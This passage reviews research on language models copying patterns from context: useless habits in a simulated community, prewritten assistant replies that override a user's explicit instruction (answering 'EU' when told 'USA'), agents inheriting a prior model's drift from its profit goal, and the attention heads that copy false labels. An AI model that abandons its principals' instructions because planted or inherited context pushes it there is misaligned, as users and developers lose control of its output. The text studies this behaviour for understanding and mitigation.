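An agent might also copy a habit as a precaution. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that the community requires the Δ. If exclusion would cost it L and writing the Δ costs c, including the Δ is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

Writing one character takes almost no effort, so even a small suspicion that a marker matters justifies including it. An agent that fully understood its situation might therefore include every marker.

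In the version of the experiment with a 200-word limit, copying a habit leaves fewer words for everything else. A sonnet, at fourteen lines of about eight words each, would take up more than half the limit. The ten lengthy habits also included a run of alliterative sentences from A to Z, a timeline with at least six dated entries, and at least twelve numbered reasoning steps. The researchers told both the newcomer and the component about the limit.

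Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply in nearly all the systems. With Gemma 4 31B, both fell by over 50% in all four designs. The drop was especially large in systems that had copied the most in the earlier test. Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying the habits and ran out of room for the answer and the norm.

That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the paper reports the fall in performance, not how often the newcomer copied the long habits. The newcomer might have left out the sonnet and then lost the required symbol while shortening the message. Long habits also fill the members' messages with irrelevant text, which could make the norm harder to find even for a model that copied none of it. Keupp and colleagues, by contrast, directly observed that children copied less when copying did damage.

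It is also unclear how much the word limit added in the cost test, because the newcomer's standard prompt, as Wynn and colleagues print it, already tells it to keep its final response under 200 words. If they used that prompt throughout, the main differences in the cost test were that the habits were longer and that the component also knew the limit. Some of those habits, such as bullet points and numbered steps, are also common in language models' answers.

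A clearer test would include habits that take few words and habits that take many, with and without a word limit, and count the copied habits in each condition. If copying fell only for the wordy habits under a word limit, the models would be taking length into account. If it stayed the same, Wynn and colleagues' interpretation would have much stronger support.

### Would larger models do better?

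The newcomer was a small model, and most of the components used small models too. The newcomer's size matters less than it might seem, because the component determines the final wording of each message. A better rewriting model did not solve the problem in this experiment, since the systems that followed norms best also copied the most habits. But none of the components used a model close to the strongest available.

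Stronger models seem better at learning norms. In the group chats designed by Jacniacki and Bilski, other participants reacted when the tested model broke a hidden norm, for instance by mocking it or telling it directly that it had broken one. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, changed its tone or otherwise backed down in 84% of such cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 80%. Four weaker models with downloadable weights did so in 58% to 72%.

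The two stronger models, Claude and Gemini, also learned more from watching. The more examples of the norm they had seen before first breaking it, the less often they broke it afterwards (correlations of −0.33 for Claude and −0.24 for Gemini). The correlation was close to zero for the other four models. However, each chat tested a single norm and had no deliberately added habits, so these results do not show that stronger models copy more selectively. A model that learns more from other people's behaviour could also copy more of their meaningless habits.

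Li and colleagues tested this more directly. They placed models in a simulated space, such as a café or clothing shop, where a newcomer must complete errands among other agents. Each space follows one of 50 hidden norms, such as leaving only by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns or queuing in a zigzag. A red X appears for one turn on any agent that breaks it. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, then completes new errands without further learning.

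Claude Opus 5 finished its errands without breaking the norm in 55% of test episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24%. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its score to 91%, so most of its earlier failures came from not having worked out the norm.

Li and colleagues then took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. This is evidence that at least some language models can tell a rule from a habit. The test was harder than the community debate in one respect, because every other agent had the habit and the model could not dismiss it as one member's quirk.

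The task was easier in other respects. The red X immediately marks the agent that broke the norm, while a refusal in the debate could be a response to anything in a long message. The researchers also chose norms that the model had already mastered. A perfect score shows that the model obeyed the norm, but not that it avoided the additional behaviour, because copying an action that nobody punishes doesn't necessarily lower the score. GPT-5.6 Sol might have known that the behaviour was unnecessary and still copied it, as many children do.

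The same experiments suggest why habits might be hard to unlearn. The models improved their descriptions of the norm most after breaking it themselves, less after seeing others break it, and hardly at all after seeing others behave acceptably. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It watched agents break this imaginary rule 173 times without penalty, but gave up the idea only after it received a penalty for one of its own moves.

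In the community debate, a newcomer could learn that the Δ is unnecessary by seeing another member leave it out and still get a reply, but this is the kind of evidence these models use least. The newcomer can't learn it from its own experience if it always includes the Δ with the required symbol, because it then gets a reply every time.

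## Demonstrated turns that contradict an instruction

In the community debate, nobody had told the newcomer to leave out the Δ, so copying it broke no instruction. Camassa and Shiller tested what models do when prewritten replies, presented as the model's own, contradict the user's explicit instructions.

In one trial, the model is instructed to answer "USA". The first three questions ask for the author of *Anna Karenina*, the chemical symbol for oxygen and the capital of Ireland. The prewritten reply to each is "EU", and the user never comments on these replies. The user then asks for the atomic number of carbon, and the model writes the answer itself. "USA" scores 1 and "EU" scores 0. The task requires no knowledge, so a model can't fail because the question is too hard.

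N is the number of prewritten replies, which is three in this trial. Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models on every instruction, using twelve values of N between 1 and 50 and 35 sets of questions at each value. In five versions the reply was a fixed phrase, such as "USA" or "The earth is round". In eight others the replies varied with the question. In one of these, the user asked for Russian translations and the prewritten replies were in French. In another, the user asked for JavaScript and the replies contained Python.

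### How soon models stop obeying

With fixed phrases, the average instruction-following rate ranged from 1% to 99% across models. The averages below cover all twelve values of N, and the third column gives the smallest N at which the rate was 50% or lower.

| Model | Average, fixed phrase | First N at 50% or lower, fixed phrase | Average, varied replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% |
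| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% |

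A model can have a low average even if it followed the instruction at first. For example, a model that always obeyed after one contrary reply and never after two or more would average one-twelfth, or about 8%. Camassa and Shiller write that six models were still above 50% at N = 3, but their own list of switching points shows only four, the two Llamas and the two Claudes. By either count, two or three contrary replies were enough to override a plain instruction in most models.

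General ability did not significantly predict which models would keep following the instruction. With fixed phrases, the rates did not correlate significantly with scores on GPQA, which has hard science questions, or IFBench, which tests following precise instructions. With varied replies, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55 and narrowly missed significance. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

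Post-training made some difference in OLMo 3.1 32B, the only model that Camassa and Shiller tested at several stages. After training on sample conversations alone, it obeyed in 4% of trials, whether the replies were fixed phrases or varied. Training on preferred answers raised this to 11% with fixed phrases and 22% with varied replies, and a final stage of reinforcement learning brought no further improvement. Nobody has explained why the Llama models did so much better than the rest.

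The smallest N was 1, so the experiment has no control without demonstrations. This hardly matters for "USA" and "EU", since a model would be unlikely to write "EU" if it hadn't appeared in the conversation. It matters more when the instruction is to say "I hate being helpful", which a model might not say even without demonstrations.

The instruction also lies further back in the context as N grows, and that distance might weaken its effect. But distance can't explain why many models switched after one or two replies, when the instruction was only a few lines away. An experiment by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, also suggests that distance matters less than the pattern. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio, pursuing a temporary goal before returning to their main one. The agents returned to the main goal much more reliably when a single meaningless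 message of the same length replaced the temporary-goal phase. When random strings replaced their earlier actions, the agents did worse as the number of strings increased. The experiment used 2024 models, and Arike and colleagues call the random-string result only suggestive.

### Varied replies and repeated phrases

Eleven of the thirteen models followed the instruction more often when the replies varied than when they repeated a phrase. Unlike fixed phrases, varied replies require the model to read the question, and no two are alike. Camassa and Shiller tested these two differences separately with two further tasks on three models.

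In the first task, the user asked the model to label each question "science" or "humanities", while the prewritten replies all read "economics". The model had to read the question but write only one word. In the second task, it had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about animals while the prewritten replies were about geography, or the reverse.

| Task | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
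|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One-word label | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Random facts, in the two directions | 42%, 40% | 79%, 94% | 51%, 73% |
| The eight tasks with varied replies | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Writing varied sentences helped Gemma and GPT-5.2 a lot, while having to read the question helped only a little. Camassa and Shiller suggest that the parts of a model that copy text verbatim can easily copy a repeated word, and that writing ordinary prose may keep a model closer to its usual behaviour as an assistant.

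Llama 3.3 shows the opposite pattern. Camassa and Shiller describe it as close to the maximum on both tasks, but its scores of 51% and 73% are far below the 99% it reached with a fixed phrase. The varied replies were also longer than the fixed ones, so length may account for part of the difference. Repeating the same long paragraph in every prewritten reply would show how much of the difference is due to length.

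GPT-5.2's average with fixed phrases is 10% in the paper's main results but 17% in the comparison with its reasoning version, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both figures are far below its 57% with varied replies.

### Instructions that go against a model's training

Some models kept following the instruction for much longer when it fit their training. When the user told Claude Opus 4.6 to say "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" and the prewritten replies contradicted this, it followed the instruction 87% of the time. When the instruction and the replies were swapped, it followed the instruction 6% of the time.

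The 6% is weak evidence of copying. When the user asks for "The earth is flat" and the earlier replies read "The earth is round", a model that follows the replies is also telling the truth. Opus might have refused the instruction even without them. The 87% is more informative, because there Opus mostly resisted repeating a falsehood or a statement at odds with its training. The five fixed-phrase versions count equally towards its average of 49%, so its rate x for "USA" follows from the other figures:

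(2 × 87% + 2 × 6% + x) ÷ 5 = 49%, which gives x ≈ 59%

Opus therefore seems to have held out better than this when the instruction suited its training, and much worse when it didn't.

Few other models showed a similar gap. It was 28 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 for GPT-5.2, but no more than four for eight of the thirteen models. Many of these eight obeyed so rarely, or in Llama 3.3's case so consistently, that there was little room for a gap. The results also changed when the user asked for varied answers that mentioned liking or disliking helpfulness. Opus's gap shrank to one point, GPT-5.2's grew to 48, and Kimi K2 obeyed the instruction to express dislike 51 points more often than the one to express liking.

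### Reasoning before answering

Camassa and Shiller let two models write out their reasoning before answering, and both obeyed the instruction more often. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 obeyed 64% of the time with fixed phrases and 92% with varied replies. Hermes-4 70B's rate rose from 2% to 68% with fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% with varied replies.

Three examples of Hermes's reasoning show how it still went wrong. After 43 prewritten replies in French, it decided that the user must have wanted French and had asked for Russian by mistake. After eight replies of "I love being helpful", it concluded that the assistant was programmed to avoid negative statements, and gave the same reply. In a trial with "USA" and "EU", it recognised that the earlier replies were wrong and reasoned that every answer from then on should be "USA", but then answered "EU".

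The French case is an understandable but mistaken guess about what the user wanted. The "EU" case is harder to explain as any kind of guess, because Hermes had already reached the right conclusion. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each kind of failure occurs.

Reasoning helped more in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Models kept a running total over many turns, and the researchers planted errors in what looked like the models' earlier answers. Models that answered directly made more mistakes when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned first were largely unaffected. One possible reason that reasoning helped more here is that a model can check a sum by working it out again, but it can't calculate whether the user still wants Russian after 43 replies in French.

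### Can models predict what they will do?

In another version of the fixed-phrase trials, Camassa and Shiller asked each model, just before the last question, whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were correct 83.5% of the time. The models predicted they would follow the instruction in 14.3% of trials but followed it in 26.8%.

The accuracy is less impressive because the models rarely followed the instruction. Predicting every time that they would not follow it would have been right 73.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash never followed the instruction in this test and predicted this correctly every time. Llama 3.3 followed it in 93% of trials but predicted it would in only 14%, and its predictions were right 21% of the time.

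The question also changed how often some models obeyed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed 41% of the time without the question and 14% with it, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to 33%. Each prediction stayed in the context when the model answered, so predicting "EU" could make the model more likely to say it. Correct predictions may therefore reflect this influence as well as any self-knowledge.

### Longer tasks and real conversations

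A conversation in which the assistant ignores a simple request in fifty identical replies is artificial. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task. Agents ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, but stakeholders sent messages urging them to put the environment first. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps.

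The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had moved money into low-emission shares. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in that direction, although their own instructions were still to maximise profit. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal. Models that reasoned resisted better, but to very different degrees.

Unlike Camassa and Shiller's experiment, this one included a control without the inherited history, in which the same models kept to their goal. Menon and colleagues also tested which goal the models chose when a user message openly contradicted the developer's instructions. Qwen3-235B kept to the developer's goal more often than most models in that test, but it was among those that continued the drift when given the inherited history.

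Imitation may not explain all of the drift. In a related test, several models invested new money correctly but did not sell unsuitable shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought, which could be inaction rather than imitation. Most models also recovered much better when the researchers replaced the fund with a hospital queue, so the effect depends on the task.

Earlier replies can mislead a model even when nobody has planted them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked for code using UMAP, a method for visualising data, and later asked to use t-SNE, another such method. The model switched methods but kept a setting from its earlier code, which caused a bug. Without the earlier reply in its context, it wrote correct code. Across four models and many real conversations, replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked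 as well as keeping them in full.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that agents in games and web tasks also imitate their own earlier responses. Periodically deleting most of the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54 to 69. Shorter contexts may help for other reasons too, but the model attended strongly to the corresponding positions in its earlier responses while writing a new one, which is consistent with imitation.

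### Why a model repeats "EU"

Children in puzzle-box experiments copy another person, whereas these models copied replies that appeared to be their own. They may therefore have repeated "EU" to stay consistent with those replies.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found evidence of such a preference in a different task. They asked models about the latitudes of cities, gave them advice supposedly from another model, and let them answer again. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% of the time when it couldn't. A model that simply repeats text in its context would also change its answer less often when it could see it, but Kumaran and colleagues attribute the difference to a drive to stay consistent with earlier choices.

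However, prewritten replies may not fully count as a model's own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models continue their own text with more confidence than text by other models. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised only 9% to 35% of inserted passages that went against its preferences, and that resistance to such passages depended more on the conflict with preferences than on recognising the insertion. A reply as short as "EU" has very little style for a model to recognise.

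Camassa and Shiller tested the consistency explanation more directly by telling six models that the user had written some of the assistant's replies and would stop doing so at some point. They also told the models to take care always to answer "USA". Compliance rose from 14% to 54% for Gemma-3 12B, from 8% to 35% for Gemma-3 27B and from 37% to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It barely improved for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 7% to 11%, and fell from 100% to 52% for Llama 3.3. The average gain of eight points was not statistically significant.

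Camassa and Shiller attribute Llama's 48-point drop to noise, but a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance with 15 trials at each value of N. It may have been unclear to Llama whether the user was still dictating the replies. The gains are also hard to interpret because the warning repeated the instruction, which might have helped on its own. But if models copied only to be consistent with themselves, the warning should have removed nearly all the copying, and it clearly didn't.

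A single sentence can also override an instruction even when it isn't presented as the model's own reply. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. The instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word, here "letter", from 0% to 59%. Adding a sentence that used "mouse" normally, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", made "mouse" the more likely completion again. Such sentences had almost no effect without the instruction.

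A tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier statements can't explain the model's behavior here, because it apparently hadn't said anything yet. The effect may have come partly from the word "mouse" appearing again, since models tend to repeat words they have just read. The study covers one fairly small model and measures only the probability of the next word, so it doesn't show that larger models would abandon an instruction as easily.

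Another possibility is that models take the user's failure to object as agreement. A person who asks for "USA", receives "EU" fifty times and keeps asking questions seems not to mind. Developers train models to adapt when users change their requests. *IHEval* (2025) reports that models follow the latest instruction almost as well when an earlier one conflicts with it (an average score of 84.2) as when there is no conflict (85.9). A model that treats a lack of objection as a new request may be applying this training too broadly, as Hermes seems to have done with the French translations.

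However, several models switched after a single wrong reply, when the user's silence is weaker evidence of consent. Treating silence as consent also doesn't explain why Hermes answered "EU" after concluding that the user wanted "USA". That looks more like continuing a pattern, in which each "EU" makes another more likely. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the user object to every "EU", or by attributing the same replies to another assistant. Objections should stop the "EU" replies if the model was treating silence as consent, and the change of author should stop them if it was staying consistent with its own earlier replies. If the model was only continuing a pattern, it might go on answering "EU" in both cases.

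## Copied wrong answers and the circuits that copy them

Researchers have traced language models' tendency to continue patterns to particular transformer components, mostly by giving models examples with wrong answers. The way these components work isn't specific to wrong answers, so they may also help explain why models copy useless markers.

### How an induction head copies

A transformer processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and the attention heads in each layer add information from earlier tokens to that list. Suppose the context reads "bolo fenk tarn bolo", and each of these made-up words is a single token. An induction head helps to predict the next word as follows:

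1. In an early layer, another head (a previous-token head) copies each token's identity to the position after it. The position of "fenk" now also carries the information that "bolo" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "bolo" attends to any position that carries this information, and so finds "fenk".
3. The head copies "fenk" forward and makes it more likely as the next word.

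*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because "fenk" and the second "bolo" have no information in common at first. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that disabling heads in small models shows that in-context learning depends on induction heads. These heads appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, but it still retrieves tokens by matching repeated text.

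*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes induction heads as performing induction over the context rather than the training data. If a document contains "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and later "The capital of Australia is", an induction head makes "Sydney" more likely, whether or not the earlier sentence was true or served any purpose. Other components may make "Canberra" more likely at the same time, and the model's answer depends on the combined effect.

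Some heads copy meanings instead of exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words as units and are responsible for tasks such as translating a word. Models need token-level heads to copy nonsense. When the researchers disabled these token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A marker such as "velmish" has no meaning to paraphrase, so a model probably needs the token-level heads to copy it. That would fit Camassa and Shiller's suggestion about why models copy a repeated word so easily.

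### Models that are given false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, examined what happens inside a model while it copies wrong answers. They used 14 text-classification datasets, with tasks such as judging a sentence's sentiment or a news story's topic. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples and a new item to classify. In the main condition with false labels, they swapped the labels consistently, so every item from one class had the same wrong label.

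The 11 models tested were all small by current standards, and included GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and Llama-2-7B. With 40 examples, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were false than when they were correct. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the specific wrong label that the examples gave for that class twice as often after 40 false examples as at the start, so it wasn't just making random errors.

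Halawi and colleagues tracked how the answer developed by converting the model's internal state after each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and false examples. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged sharply between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with false ones. Halawi and colleagues call this decline overthinking, because stopping earlier would have given a better answer.

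They then disabled parts of GPT-J after layer 16:

| Disabled after layer 16 | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 37% |
| Whole layers | 64% | 48% |
| Attention heads only | 64% | 48% |
| Other processing units only | 66% | 38% |

Disabling the late attention heads helped as much as disabling the whole layers, so these heads seem to cause most of the loss in accuracy. The effect was much smaller in other models. Disabling late layers raised accuracy with false labels by about three points in GPT-2 XL and one point in GPT-NeoX.

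Halawi and colleagues next looked for what they call false induction heads, individual attention heads that find earlier items of the same class and copy their labels. In a toy task whose examples labelled tomatoes, garlic and kale as "sport", one of these heads attended to those labels when the new item was "beet". Disabling the five strongest, about 1% of GPT-J's heads, narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and false labels by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets. It barely affected accuracy with correct labels, and disabling five random heads made little difference. Since the researchers had chosen the heads using only the toy task, they appear to copy labels in many kinds of text. But most of the gap remained, and when only half the labels were false, disabling the heads narrowed it by just 15%.

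A model that follows 40 consistently swapped labels may be partly learning a new code, which could be what the user wants. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J also lost 15 points when the labels were random and there was no code to learn. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", the middle layers no longer gave better-than-chance answers, which suggests that their earlier success came from what the model had already learned about the real labels.

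*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a similar case, in which the examples teach a model to give sums that are one too high. It reports that models do such tasks in two steps, in this case working out the true sum and then adding one. It also identifies two further groups of heads that help to process false examples, which may partly explain why disabling five heads left most of the gap.

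### A circuit that retrieves labels

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed description of this kind of copying. It studies three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, "foo" follows pleasant sentences and "bar" follows unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence. These labels are arbitrary, so the model can learn them only from the examples.

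About twenty heads in the middle layers add the class of each example sentence to the position of its label. The position of the first "bar" then encodes both the label and the fact that it followed an unpleasant sentence. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare its class with the classes stored at the labels and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao describe these upper-layer heads as induction heads that match on class instead of on an exact token.

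The test used pairs of prompts that differed in a single example. Replacing that example's sentence with one of the opposite class, while keeping the label, moved the model's answer strongly towards the other label. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class had little effect. Disabling twenty of the reader heads roughly halved the odds of the right label, but no single reader head was essential.

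The circuit also has a kind of switch, made up of heads in the early layers that detect whether any label has appeared more than once. If none has, the reader heads attend mostly to the start of the prompt and copy no particular label. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six. The switch keeps the model from copying a label after every arrow in ordinary text, but it doesn't protect against false labels, because they repeat as often as true ones.

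About two dozen other heads suppress the most recent label. Disabling them roughly quadrupled the odds of the right label but biased the model towards whichever label came last. Removing heads to reduce copying therefore has to leave in place those that already suppress it.

Gao and Gao found the same types of components in models from one family, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The same heads still retrieved labels after training on instructions, so post-training had evidently not removed the copying mechanism. But the study covers only sentence labelling, so it is unclear whether the same circuit would copy a pointless habit in an ordinary conversation.

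### Reducing the damage

Individual neurons, as well as attention heads, are involved in copying. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, studied models that repeat an answer from the examples instead of working out the pattern behind them. They used a synthetic task to find neurons that favoured copying, then removed them. This improved performance on a range of other tasks, both in transformers and in state-space models, which have a different architecture.

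In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) confirmed that false examples cause overthinking in Llama 2 and Llama 3, and used this finding to build a safeguard. After each layer in the second half of the model, their system checks how confident the model is in its leading answer. If the confidence passes a threshold, the system gives that answer and skips the remaining layers. If the confidence never passes the threshold, the system answers the question without the context.

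To choose the threshold, the researchers measure on sample questions how much the context hurts:

harm from context = error with context − error without context

A negative value means the context helped. The method uses a threshold chosen to keep the average harm below a preset limit, and this guarantee holds for new questions if they resemble the samples. In tests on eight classification tasks and one question-answering task, the average harm stayed within the limit.

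In the question-answering task, the system discarded 3.0% of misleading passages and 0.9% of helpful ones. When it discarded a misleading passage, the answer without the passage was better 71% of the time. The system therefore responds to misleading context, but it keeps most misleading passages and relies on early stopping to handle them.

The guarantee concerns the average, so individual answers can still be badly wrong. The safeguard helps little when a model needs the examples to do the task at all, because its answer without them will be poor too. It also would not reduce pointless copying, because a correct answer that ends in "velmish" is still correct and adds nothing to the measured harm.

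### Copying as a response to evidence

These studies describe the components that copy, but they don't explain why a model may be given several examples without copying them and then abruptly start. One explanation is that each example is evidence about what kind of text the model is processing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, point out that the parts of a training document usually belong together, so a model predicts better if it infers what they have in common. They argue that a model makes the same inference from a list of examples, and they reproduced in-context learning in small models trained on artificial text with this structure.

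Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea into a formula. The odds of a behaviour are the probability that the model shows it divided by the probability that it doesn't. On a logarithmic scale, evidence from separate examples adds up:

log-odds after the examples = prior log-odds + evidence from the examples

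The prior reflects how likely the behaviour is before the model has seen any examples. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the prior is −6 and each demonstration adds 0.5. After N demonstrations, the log-odds are −6 + 0.5N, which reaches zero at N = 12:

| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% |
| 8 | −2 | 12% |
| 12 | 0 | 50% |
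| 16 | +2 | 88% |
| 20 | +4 | 98% |

Every demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, but the first eight raise the probability of copying by only 12 percentage points and the next eight by 76. A model can therefore seem resistant to copying while steadily moving towards it. Two models might switch at different points because their priors differ or because they weight each example differently, and the number of contrary replies needed before a model outputs "EU" isn't enough to tell which.

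In real models, each further example counts for less. Bigelow and colleagues therefore use this version:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly additional examples lose weight. In the illustration, the behaviour becomes more likely than not after 12 demonstrations if α is 0, and after 144 if α is 0.5.

They tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted a particular personality. They also changed the model's internal activations directly, which in their account alters the prior. The formula's predictions correlated closely with the model's behaviour at intervention strengths they had left out when fitting it (r = 0.98). The formula describes the average curve well, but that doesn't show that the model calculates odds. Copying heads could produce a similar curve. Gao and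 Gao found that when a prompt contained more matching examples, many reader heads divided roughly the same total attention among them, which may be one reason that later examples add less.

The formula works less well when the examples disagree. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four small models tasks they could solve only by learning from the examples. In one task, the model had to work out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stood for. All but one of the examples followed the same rule. The exception might show multiplication when the others showed addition.

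That one false example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when the list also contained seven correct examples. If all examples carried equal weight, the false one should have cancelled one of the seven and left strong evidence for the right rule. The drop also depended on the false example's position in the list, which equal weighting can't explain.

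When a false example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the false rule 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. These figures would be less striking if only two wrong operations were possible, since random errors would then match the false rule half the time. But it is hard to explain the copying as an attempt to do what the user wanted, because nearly all the examples pointed to another rule.

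Jiao and colleagues found traces of both rules in the middle layers, but a clear preference only in the late layers. Disabling five to ten of the heads involved improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, but never by more than 2% in Qwen3-4B. As with GPT-J, these heads account for only part of the problem.

### When labels matter less

Models don't copy everything in their examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples' labels with random ones, and performance barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples still helped by showing which labels were available, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer.

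This seems to conflict with Halawi and colleagues' findings, but the two studies made the labels wrong in different ways. Consistently swapped labels all support the same wrong answer, whereas random labels in a two-way task are right about half the time. In the evidence account, random labels largely cancel out, so the model falls back on what it already knows. The result also depends on the model. According to Halawi and colleagues, Min and colleagues found that correct labels mattered a great deal for GPT-J.

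The choice of examples also affects how much wrong labels hurt performance. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) selected examples similar to the item the model had to classify. Random labels then lowered performance significantly on almost every dataset. This would be expected if heads copy labels from similar items, since closer matches should lead them to copy wrong labels more.

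Accurate examples can also mislead a model. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 labelled examples of positive and negative sentences. They then rewrote the examples to reverse their meaning and corrected the labels to match. For instance, "I can say this film is wonderful" became "I can't say this film is wonderful", with the label "negative".

After Qiu and colleagues rewrote all 32 examples, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing the example sentences with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", lowered accuracy much less, so the models hadn't simply failed to identify the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models learned the reversal as part of the rule and applied it to sentences without negation.

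This result shows that a model can pick up an unintended pattern even when every example is correct. It can't be false-label copying, because no label was false. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected, which suggests that newer, larger models are better at ignoring such patterns.

### Useless steps in worked examples

The closest match to a child's useless tap is a useless step in a worked solution. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, inserted such steps into examples for several kinds of problem. The solution to a base-9 sum, where digits run from 0 to 8, listed the Earth's five oceans partway through, then continued to the correct answer. In another version, the inserted steps were relevant but wrong, but the final answer was still correct.

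GPT-3.5 saw three worked examples before each new problem. Its accuracy on base-9 sums was:

| Inserted steps per example | Irrelevant but true | Relevant but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 46% |
| 2 of 10 steps | 39% | 23% |
| 4 of 12 steps | 30% | 10% |
| 6 of 14 steps | 27% | 6% |

Without any examples, it solved 7%, so examples full of irrelevant facts were still much better than none, but examples with many wrong steps did not help. The effect varied by task, and on questions about family relationships, irrelevant steps lowered accuracy by only three points on average.

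Zhou and colleagues also swapped the worked solutions between examples, so that each question came with the reasoning for a different question. Accuracy fell from 46% to 35% on base-9 sums, but it did not fall on a task that involved translating instructions into symbols. A model can evidently learn something from the general form of a solution even when its steps don't lead to the answer.

The list of oceans meets the first three conditions for overimitation because the examples demonstrate it, the sum doesn't need it, and a reader can see that it has nothing to do with arithmetic. But Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy, not how often the model added irrelevant facts to its own solutions. So GPT-3.5 might have copied the digressions, or the digressions might only have made the method harder to follow. Counting irrelevant steps in the model's solutions after clean and cluttered examples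 would distinguish the two.

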